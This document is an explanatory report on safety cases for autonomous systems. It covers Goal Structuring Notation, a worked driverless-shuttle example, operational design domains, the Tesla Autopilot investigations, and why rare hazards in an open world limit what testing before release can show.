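# Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems: Operational Limits and Safety After Deployment

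## What a safety case is and how it is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades. Developers of self-driving vehicles followed, particularly after the 2020 standard UL 4600 gave guidance on building a safety case for an autonomous product. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) counts safety cases among that industry's best practices.

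A safety case should address the setting as carefully as the machine. A bus driver who meets a flooded road can stop or turn back, even if the engineers never considered floods. Without a driver, the vehicle has to detect when it has left the conditions the safety case covers. Its designers also have to keep the safety case valid as roads, software and other people's habits change.

### Basic terms

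An autonomous system operates with little or no human supervision. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes this operation as a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. An aircraft might sense air pressure, work out its altitude from the reading, decide to climb, and climb. Older autonomous systems include London's Docklands Light Railway, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. A self-driving car, by contrast, works among people whose movements it cannot control, and nobody has fully specified its goals. It also tends to rely on machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules.

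The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56, defines the other basic terms, which come from safety engineering. A hazard is a physical situation or a state of the system that may lead to an accident, such as a worn brake. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A system is safe when its developers have shown that it meets any specific safety rules that apply and that the remaining risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The ministry wants all this considered over the system's lifecycle, from first concept to disposal. For a system that runs on software, the lifecycle includes every update after release.

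The same standard defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". UL 4600 uses nearly the same words.

Three parts make up the case. Claims are statements about the system that may be true or false. Evidence is the material that bears on them, such as test results, analyses and operating records. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to accept these claims. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, treats the explicit argument as the real novelty, since older methods of assurance also produced plenty of evidence. (An assurance case is the same kind of argument applied to any important property, such as security.)

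### An example: a driverless shuttle

Take an invented case. A university plans to run a small driverless shuttle around a loop of private road on its campus, and its safety team has to write the safety case. The team could use a six-step method by Tim Kelly of the University of York, which Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, applies to an insulin pump. The authors state a claim, define its terms, choose a strategy for supporting it and define the terms of the strategy. They then break the claim into narrower claims and repeat the process until they can point to evidence for each one. The result, with invented figures, might look like this:

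| Label | Element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The shuttle is adequately safe to carry passengers on the campus loop. |
| C1 | Context | "The shuttle" means the vehicle and software release in the current design file. |
| C2 | Context | "The campus loop" means 2 km of private road, at up to 20 km/h, in daylight, without ice or fog. |
| C3 | Context | "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard in the hazard log is ALARP. |
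| S1 | Strategy | Argue over each hazard in the hazard log. |
| A1 | Assumption | The hazard log contains every credible hazard on the loop. |
| G2 | Goal | The risk of striking a person on the road is ALARP. |
| A2 | Assumption | Nothing beside the road hides a person from the shuttle's sensors. |
| Sn1 | Solution for G2 | Track tests: the shuttle detected adult-sized and child-sized dummies at 20 m or more in all 400 runs. |
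| Sn2 | Solution for G2 | Brake tests: fully loaded on a wet road, the shuttle stopped from 20 km/h within 10.5 m. |
| G3 | Goal | The risk of passengers falling when the shuttle brakes is ALARP. |
| Sn3 | Solution for G3 | Trials with standing volunteers at the shuttle's braking limit of 2 m/s². |
| G4 | Goal | The risk of trapping a passenger in the doors is ALARP. |
| Sn4 | Solution for G4 | Door-sensor tests, and a circuit analysis showing that the shuttle cannot move with a door open. |

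The labels come from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing arguments that researchers at York developed in the 1990s. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how the goals below it together support the goal above. A solution, drawn as a circle, points to a piece of evidence. One kind of arrow runs from each goal down to whatever supports it, and another runs sideways to the context and assumptions. A small diamond under a goal means that the goal has not been supported yet.

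The argument under G2 is a short calculation. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers 5.56 metres a second. If the brakes take half a second to engage and then slow the shuttle at 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 5.56 × 0.5 + 5.56² ÷ (2 × 2), or about 10.5 m. The sensors detect people at 20 m, leaving a margin of 9.5 m. This reasoning connects Sn1 and Sn2, which would otherwise be unrelated test reports. The calculation also links G2 to G3. Harder braking would help the pedestrian but throw the standing passengers, a conflict that an argument can easily miss if it treats each hazard separately.

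None of this proves the claim. Even 400 successes in 400 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 0.75%, and that bound holds only if the runs were independent and resembled real use. Most steps in safety cases are similarly inductive, meaning that the support makes the claim likely but doesn't guarantee it.

C1 to C3 define the terms of the top claim, and so determine how much the team is claiming. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot, whose hazards in a factory differ from those in a retirement home even if the machine is identical. For self-driving vehicles, engineers call the written conditions of use, here C2, the operational design domain. An assumption, by contrast, is itself a claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems, point out that any claim becomes an assumption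 once someone asserts it without justification. The team could have made A2 a goal and supported it with evidence, such as a survey of the roadside, but chose to take it as given.

### Why regulators asked for an argument

In early safety regulation, investigators found the cause of an accident, regulators prescribed a remedy, and companies documented that they had applied it. In Rushby's history, this approach began to change in Britain in 1972, when a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators set goals without prescribing methods. Two years later an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. A release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy followed, and the European Community began to require written safety reports from hazardous plants.

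The offshore oil industry kept its older permit system until 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform exploded and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the industry. Within a decade of their adoption, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. The drop is encouraging, but other reforms were introduced over the same years, so it is unclear how much of it was due to safety cases.

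Regulators wanted to end a "check the box" mentality, in which a company meets every listed requirement without asking what could go wrong at its own plant. Fixed lists can work very well. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and as of 2015 Rushby knew of no serious aircraft incident that investigators had traced to faulty software rather than to faulty requirements for it. But the guideline does not explain why those objectives are enough, so a developer with a new method or a new kind of machine has trouble showing that the result is equally safe.

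For the shuttle, a fixed list of requirements might prescribe 400 runs with dummies and a pass mark. In a safety case, the team has to choose the tests and justify that choice, including the assumption that a dummy on a test track adequately represents a student on a bicycle. A safety case suits novel systems better but is harder to assess, because engineers have no generally accepted way of scoring an inductive argument. Regulators therefore rely largely on judgement.

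### The danger of arguing towards a fixed conclusion

Developers who choose their own evidence may pick what suits them. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan when escaped fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, and the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry into how the safety case had failed, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

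According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately kept the scale of the unfinished work from its customer. The fire hazard from the hot pipe was among these hazards. The ministry's project team later rated it "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed the work off without having read BAE's reports. A general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years, contributed to these failures. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

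Incompetence explains much of that story, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a criticism that applies to competent authors too. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) argues that confirmation bias leads people who set out to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is, and to tend to discount evidence that it is not. Hawkins reports two related complaints from Leveson's work, that teams often write the safety case once the design is finished, too late to improve the design, and that they treat the case as paperwork.

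The notation can make this problem worse because it puts the conclusion first. In the shuttle example, the team wrote "the shuttle is adequately safe" at the top of the page before running any tests. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, warned that GSN can turn into a "self-fulfilling prophesy" for this reason, and described diagrams yards long whose complexity gave false comfort. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable, but he proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them.

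Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases and reject some of the criticism, including the premise that developers only write them at the end, but they accept the central point that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias may be impossible to produce.

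Independent review is the traditional safeguard. It works only if reviewers do the work, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod affair shows, and do it early enough to make a difference. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) observe in *Assurance 2.0* that outside reviewers usually arrive late and only from time to time. They propose that the people writing a safety case search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, as systematically as they search for hazards, and record what they find in the case.

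An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, the shuttle team may have run its 400 detection tests on the previous software release. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a trial log in which the shuttle failed to detect a wheelchair user. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists three ways to deal with a defeater under this scheme: show that it is mistaken, change the system or the case to remove the problem, or record it as a residual doubt that somebody must knowingly accept. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe, to see how convincing it is.

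They apply the same discipline to each piece of evidence. A biased author asks whether the evidence fits the claim. The better test is whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. For a claim c and evidence e, one measure of this is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose good detection results on the current software have a probability of 0.9 if the detector works and 0.1 if it does not. The measure is then 0.8, which is strong support. Results from the old release might have been just as good whether or not the new detector works. With 0.9 on both sides the measure is zero, and 400 successful runs count for nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting real numbers into the formula; a rough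 "low" or "high" is enough to expose the problem.

They would also object to assumption A1. G2, G3 and G4 together establish G1 only if the hazard log is complete, so the team should make completeness a claim and support it with evidence from the hazard analysis. Hawkins builds similar challenges into the writing process by having writers look for objections to each layer of the argument before starting the next.

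These remedies are sensible, but Bloomfield and Rushby defend theirs with logic and worked examples, not accident records. A search for defeaters is also limited by what the analysts can imagine, so *CoDefeater* (2024) examines whether language models can suggest doubts that human analysts have missed.

### What the top claim rests on

Suppose the shuttle team does everything well. The tests cover the right software, an outsider has read every page, and the shuttle enters service. In November a building contractor starts parking vans along the loop. A student steps out from behind one, 5 m ahead of the shuttle. The shuttle needs 10.5 m to stop, so it is still travelling at about 17 km/h when it reaches the student.

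Every test result in the case is still correct, but assumption A2, that nothing beside the road hides a person, is no longer true. Wagner and Carlan borrow a distinction from logic: an argument is valid if its premises give enough support to its conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. Between September and November, the shuttle's argument remained valid but stopped being sound, although nobody had changed the vehicle or the document. Noticing such a change is one reason for developers to keep testing the safety case against operating data after release.

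When the road freezes, G1 no longer applies, because C2 excludes ice. G1 has not become false, but the university has no argument for running the shuttle that day. The Ministry of Defence's current guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), tells project managers who release equipment with limits on its use to work out who needs to know about the limits and how to enforce compliance. On a crewed bus, the driver does much of that job. On the shuttle, the limit "without ice or fog" cannot be enforced on an icy morning until the team gives the vehicle, or someone in a control room, a way to recognise ice and keep the shuttle in its depot.

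## How the operational design domain limits what a safety case claims

Line C2 of the shuttle's safety case confines the vehicle to a 2 km loop in daylight without ice or fog. This is a very short definition of an operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), an international standard, provides a common format for longer definitions.

Until then, people had used the term loosely. Osborne and Hawkins list six competing definitions in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*. One covers everything a vehicle can meet on the road, and another only the conditions in which it can operate safely. ISO 34503 uses ODD in the second sense, to mean the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to operate safely. It uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions where the vehicle will run. For the shuttle, that means the campus all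 year round, including frosts and contractors' vans. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the target domain.

### What an ODD contains

ISO 34503 sorts operating conditions under three headings. Scenery is whatever stays in its place, including traffic lights and opening bridges. Environmental conditions are the weather, particles in the air, light and the vehicle's data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Under these headings, the shuttle team might expand C2 as follows, again with invented figures:

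| Category | Attribute | Conditions for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | The campus loop; no public roads |
| Scenery | Drivable area | One paved lane, 2 km long, dry or wet, without ice or standing water |
| Scenery | Special structures | Two pedestrian crossings; no tunnels or bridges |
| Scenery | Temporary structures | None: no scaffolding or building works beside the road |
| Environment | Weather | Above 3 °C; rain up to 4 mm an hour; no snow |
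| Environment | Particulates | No fog, smoke or dust that cuts visibility below 100 m |
| Environment | Illumination | Daylight |
| Environment | Connectivity | A working data link to the control room |
| Dynamic | Traffic agents | People on foot, in wheelchairs and on bicycles; no other motor vehicles, moving or parked |
| Dynamic | Subject vehicle | Up to 20 km/h, or 10 km/h within 30 m of a crossing |

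Some entries include a condition, some exclude one, and the speed limit depends on where the shuttle is. ISO allows all three forms and asks for objective boundaries, such as measured visibility below 100 m instead of "foggy", which people may judge differently.

The ban on parked vehicles replaces assumption A2, that nothing beside the road hides a person. Under this ODD, the contractor's vans put the shuttle outside its operating conditions in November, so the collision with the student no longer counts against the claim. But the ban makes the student safer only if someone notices the vans and stops the shuttle.

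### How the ODD shapes the evidence

Each entry in the table adds or removes work for the shuttle team. Since the loop has no other motor vehicles, the team can leave head-on collisions with lorries out of the hazard log. Since the ODD includes rain, the team has to consider wet brakes and droplets on the camera. Osborne and Hawkins point out that the list of objects a vehicle must recognise also determines what data engineers need to train and check its detection software. The shuttle team would collect pictures of cyclists in drizzle but not of lorries at night.

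The team also derives its tests from the ODD. Under ISO 34503, it first turns the listed conditions into scenarios, such as a wet road at noon with a cyclist ahead. It then adds behaviour, including unsafe behaviour such as the cyclist swerving around a puddle without looking. Next, the team compares all the scenarios with the ODD to find conditions that no test covers. The standard also calls for scenarios at the ODD's boundary and beyond it, to check that nobody can use the vehicle outside the ODD.

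A mistake in the ODD is hard to catch because the team builds its tests from the same document. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area. If its engineers list "people" without separating children from adults, they may miss differences that affect safety. They might train and test the detector on adults alone, and the tests would still pass a coverage check for people. The guidance also describes an office robot whose designers list doors but not the doors' materials, although some laser sensors cannot detect a translucent door.

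### Three standards, three treatments of the environment

Makers of self-driving vehicles work mainly with three safety standards, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions in these standards.

ISO 26262, published in 2018, covers malfunctions in all road vehicles. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The standard covers the hazard of the shuttle hitting a student because its camera failed. Engineers take the environment into account when they rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters, and how well someone could control the vehicle if the fault occurred. Koopman and Widen call the last factor potentially problematic for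 a vehicle with nobody at the wheel. They also think the standard assumes that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its designers' intentions.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, keeps the same definition of safety but also covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, low sun may blind a working camera, or the specification may omit wheelchairs. The standard defines the term ODD. Developers look for hazardous scenarios, fix what they find, and repeat the process until the remaining risk is reasonable. According to Koopman and Widen, the standard assumes that developers can find enough of these scenarios before release.

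UL 4600 covers the vehicle as a whole and treats it as safe if its overall risk is acceptable. The safety case has to define what acceptable means. The standard counts damage to property, animals and the environment as well as injuries to people, and it strongly recommends adding up the risks from separate hazards. It also gives safety case authors long lists of prompts about unusual features of the ODD. Its treatment is the broadest of the three, though it leaves a lot to those authors' judgement. Its definition of a safety case, like the Ministry of Defence's, is still limited to a given environment.

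Koopman and Widen mainly object that engineers have traditionally relied on people to observe operational limits, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. They argue that the definition of safety for autonomous systems must itself include keeping the system within its operational design domain (ODD), and they propose new definitions that include this requirement.

### Drawing the boundary

An ODD can have too much detail or too little. Osborne and Hawkins, of the University of York, warn of a "state explosion" if analysts try to list every object that could ever appear, with its size, colour and texture. Most of that detail would not affect safety. But with too little detail, analysts miss foreseeable hazards.

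The York method describes an operating context in three parts: the domain, the tasks the system can perform by itself, and the scenarios that may arise while it performs them. To judge how serious a front laser sensor failure would be on a shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks, for example, an analyst needs to know what the shuttle is doing, what is around it, and whether it is about to cross a junction. The York engineers therefore develop the three parts together. They keep the first draft of the domain deliberately coarse and add detail only when a design decision or a safety analysis shows that it matters. They can leave "moisture" as a single word until they have chosen the tyres and cameras, and may then need to specify water on the road, drops on a lens, or both.

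In the safety case, the team must support the context with a separate argument showing that the domain model includes every element that could affect safety, each in enough detail, and that the team has found the relevant scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues suggest review by people with varied experience, aided by simulations, and comparison with data from systems already in use. They concede that nobody can list every scenario on a city street. The method looks sensible, but Osborne and Hawkins offer it for review, using a delivery robot as their example. The example illustrates the method but doesn't test whether it catches more hazards than the alternatives.

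A newer approach starts from recordings. Experts often know the range of each condition but not how the conditions interact, particularly where weather is involved. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore derive the ODD from states that a system has already been in. Each recorded state i gives any new state x a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which is highest when the two are identical and falls as they move apart. The method combines the scores:

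α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded states give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give zero, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The state being tested counts as inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using recordings they had held back, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of normal states. Engineers can also supply states they know are outside the ODD, and the method then shrinks the boundary to exclude them.

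Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested this method on early versions of an AI-based system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They knew the correct ODD, so they could check the result. More than 99% of the test states that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of normal states, the method recognised only 59% of the states that belonged inside for the system's vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the true ODD.

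Those errors are on the cautious side. A more serious limitation, according to the researchers, is that the method finds conditions with plentiful data, even though operation in them may not be safe. If the shuttle had often passed the library too fast during trials, the method would include that speed in its ODD. The researchers recommend using the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside expert knowledge.

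### Why developers bound the claim

Without a boundary, developers could hardly collect enough evidence. Suppose ten conditions matter to the shuttle and each can take five values, which gives 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations. If the ODD allows only two values for each condition, 1,024 combinations remain, and a small team could plausibly simulate them all. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) points out that testing supports a claim only for the parts of the ODD the tests cover. A narrow claim with good evidence is more useful to a regulator than a broad claim with gaps in its evidence.

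A boundary also lets developers release a system in stages. The university could run the shuttle in daylight for a year, then use what it learned to build a safety case for dusk. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of its driverless Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. According to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the company plans to add vehicles and locations gradually. Each stage puts fewer people at risk than a general release would, and produces evidence for the next.

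Weyns and Andersson write the enlarged ODD as the old one plus a new region, but they stress that the system itself must also change to cover that region. If the shuttle team retrains its detector for dusk, the detector may behave differently at noon, so the team will need to repeat the daytime tests.

Some limits reduce the harm when the system fails. Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon" lets owners move their cars by phone over short distances in car parks and on private property. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the US regulator NHTSA knew of about 100 crashes but no injuries or deaths, and that it closed its investigation after finding that the feature was linked only to low-speed incidents. That is not a good record for software, but at parking speed the crashes mostly caused minor property damage.

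### The risk outside the boundary

People near the vehicle face the risk from all of its operation, including the hours outside the ODD. The York guidance reflects this by splitting its top claim, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, into one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it. The same split works as a sum:

total risk = (share of time inside × risk inside) + (share of time outside × risk outside)

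A hypothetical vehicle has a 1 in 10 million chance of a serious accident per hour inside its ODD and a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour outside it. The vehicle spends 1% of its time outside.

- Inside: 0.99 × 0.0000001 = 0.000000099 per hour
- Outside: 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 per hour
- Total: 0.000001099 per hour, or about 1.1 in a million

About 91% of the risk arises outside the ODD, so the total is eleven times the figure that the developer could truthfully quote for operation inside it. Halving the time spent outside would cut the total risk by about 45%, while halving the risk inside would cut it by less than 5%. With these figures, four seconds an hour outside the ODD would produce half the total risk.

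The thousandfold difference between the two risks is invented, and the result depends on it. A cautious developer might set the ODD well within what the vehicle can handle, and leaving it would then add little danger. Developers collect most of their evidence inside the ODD, so they tend to know least about the two numbers that matter most here, the share of time the vehicle spends outside it and the risk during that time. Some of that time may also go unnoticed, because the written conditions will not include a hazard that nobody foresaw. The original C2 did not cover parked vans, so a log of the shuttle's time outside its ODD would have shown zero on the day of the collision.

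### Who keeps the system inside

ISO 34503 calls for designers to provide fallback manoeuvres for a vehicle that leaves its ODD, but it does not cover requirements for monitoring the ODD's conditions. In most cars with automated features, the maker leaves this monitoring to the driver. The best-documented example is Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system and not an autonomous one, because the driver must supervise it constantly, but its history is relevant because Tesla wrote limits for it and relied on drivers to observe them.

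On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot engaged hit a lorry's trailer at 69 mph as the lorry crossed US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. The car went under the trailer and its driver died. The owner's manual, quoted in the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads". A driver could reasonably have read that as including US Highway 441, but the road had 34 side roads and driveways in the five miles around the crash site. The NTSB found that the site was outside Autopilot's operational design domain, according to a copy of its findings in the AI Incident Database.

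The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It named Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing factor.

NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation in August 2021, after a series of Teslas on Autopilot had run into vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. According to *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), NHTSA examined 191 crashes closely and set aside 85 because outside factors had contributed or the information was inadequate. In about a quarter of the other 106, the main factor appeared to be using Autopilot in conditions the owner's manual warned about, such as ice, rain or roads with cross traffic. In about half, the driver had not responded adequately.

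Many of these drivers had been complying with Autopilot's check for hands on the steering wheel. In nine of eleven emergency-scene crashes with detailed data, the driver received no alert until the last minute before impact. Yet in the crashes for which NHTSA had video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. A driver could pass the check without watching the road, and the check did not test whether Autopilot was meant for that road.

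By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, the agency had analysed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them, because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
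- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

Thirteen of the crashes killed a total of 14 people. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak checks on drivers and its permissiveness had left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The investigators found the same gap in crashes on slippery roads where drivers had used Autopilot outside Tesla's recommendations.

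These counts show that drivers regularly used Autopilot outside the recommended conditions, despite a warning in the manual. But they are not enough to fill in the risk formula or calculate how much more dangerous this was, because NHTSA did not report how many hours people drove on Autopilot inside and outside those conditions.

In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US vehicles with Autopilot and sent them a software update. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* lists more prominent alerts, extra checks when the driver uses Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. The update therefore increased driver monitoring but still allowed Autosteer on roads outside its intended conditions.

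On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and concerns from the agency's own preliminary tests. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. By January 2026 Tesla had updated almost 99% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion about whether the remedy worked.

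Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, which also needs a supervising driver, has raised similar questions. In October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, the agency began investigating about 2.4 million cars with the system, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The Cybercabs in Austin have no steering wheel or pedals, so their passengers cannot take over in the usual way in fog.

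## Why the operating environment cannot be fully specified before release

Engineers can write known conditions such as fog into an operational design domain (ODD), but not everything a vehicle will meet in an open world. An open world is an environment that changes after release and whose conditions nobody can fully list in advance.

### Three sources of surprise

Designers leave some conditions out of the specification because nobody thought of them. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a stop sign that tells drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. He has seen such signs at naval air stations. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, gives the more ordinary example of a vehicle that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits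 it.

A team can also list every condition separately and miss what happens when conditions combine. In August 2023, a line of driverless taxis stopped in San Francisco. Koopman and Widen report the explanation that a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile phone network, although the concert did not involve the street where the taxis stopped. Concerts, busy networks and data links are all ordinary conditions that a team might list. But 100 such conditions form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which is too many for a team to examine.

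Other hazards do not exist yet when the team writes its list. Suppose the campus shuttle enters service under an ODD that covers pedestrians, wheelchair users and cyclists, and a year later a hire firm brings electric scooters to the campus. A scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian but may travel at 20 km/h. The shuttle takes about 3.3 seconds to stop from full speed. In that time a pedestrian covers less than 5 m and the scooter covers 18 m. Software that mistakes the rider for a pedestrian may therefore ignore someone who is about to cross the shuttle's path.

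More thought and data before release would reduce the omissions and untested combinations, but would not help with scooters that had not yet arrived. Developers often assume that the data from training, testing and operation all come from the same statistical distribution, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the "closed-world assumption". Ordinary wear can break this assumption even if the surroundings stay the same, for example when a sensor's mounting degrades and the sensor starts to vibrate.

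Changes in the environment can also affect many vehicles at once. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) mentions floods, clock changes and pedestrians' Halloween costumes. A developer who plans to fix each problem after it first appears may face dozens of incidents on the same evening.

### ISO 21448's four groups of scenarios

Under ISO 21448, developers sort scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the team knows about them. For the shuttle, with invented examples, the four groups might look like this:

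| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cyclist rides ahead on a wet road, and the shuttle has passed this test. | Low sun blinds the camera at one bend, as the team found in trials. |
| Unknown | A student wears a carnival costume. Nobody has tested this, but the detector would recognise the student. | A student rides a scooter. Nobody has tested this, and the software would mistake the student for a walker. |

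Developers deal with a known hazardous scenario by changing the system or restricting its use. At the bend, the shuttle team could add a sensor that works in low sun, or stop running the shuttle at that hour. Developers use long test drives, track tests and simulation to find unknown hazardous scenarios, which they can then address in the same way.

The aim is to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios before release until the remaining risk is reasonable. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for creating test scenarios, quotes the criterion from the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF): the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour must be "sufficiently small". According to the review, the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not give the number of hazardous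 scenarios or their probability. Developers therefore have to estimate how many hazardous scenarios they have not identified.

The 2022 edition added a clause on the period after release, so more hazards were expected to be found then. But it still relies on the assumption that developers can find enough of the hazards before release, which Koopman and Widen criticise.

### The heavy-tail argument

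Whether that assumption is realistic depends on how many different hazards make up the risk. Since 2018 Koopman has argued that self-driving vehicles probably face heavy-tailed hazards, meaning a very large number of hazards that are each very rare but together make up much of the risk.

Suppose Town A has 10 hazards that a vehicle cannot handle, and the vehicle meets each of them once per 100,000 miles on average. Town B has 100,000 such hazards, and the vehicle meets each of them once per billion miles on average. In each town, the developers drive 10 million test miles and then fix every hazard they have met.

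| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Different hazards | 10 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between encounters with one particular hazard | 100,000 miles | 1 billion miles |
| Average distance between encounters with any hazard, before testing | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Hazards met during 10 million test miles | All 10, about 100 times each | About 1,000, or 1% |
| Average distance between encounters with any hazard, after the fixes | No hazards remain | About 10,100 miles |

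The two towns start out equally dangerous. With the same test programme, developers remove all of the danger in Town A but only 1% of it in Town B, even though those in Town B fix a hundred times as many faults.

The 1% comes from a standard formula for random events. If a vehicle meets a hazard once per M miles on average, the chance of having met it at least once after m miles is

1 − e^(−m/M).

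This is just under 0.01 when m is 10 million and M is 1 billion. The developers would have to drive about 690 million miles to find half of Town B's hazards, and about 4.6 billion miles to find 99%.

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives an example in which a vehicle faces 100,000 different surprises, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, the developers have seen 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), which Koopman co-wrote, explains what this means for ISO 21448. If there is a heavy tail of rare events, developers may not be able to afford to find enough unknown hazardous scenarios, even if all their evidence about known ones is good.

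The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has shown that real roads resemble Town B. Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the title of one slide. Most places probably have some hazards of each kind, so testing would produce large gains at first and then smaller and smaller ones. Developers need a way to tell from their own records how much of the tail is left.

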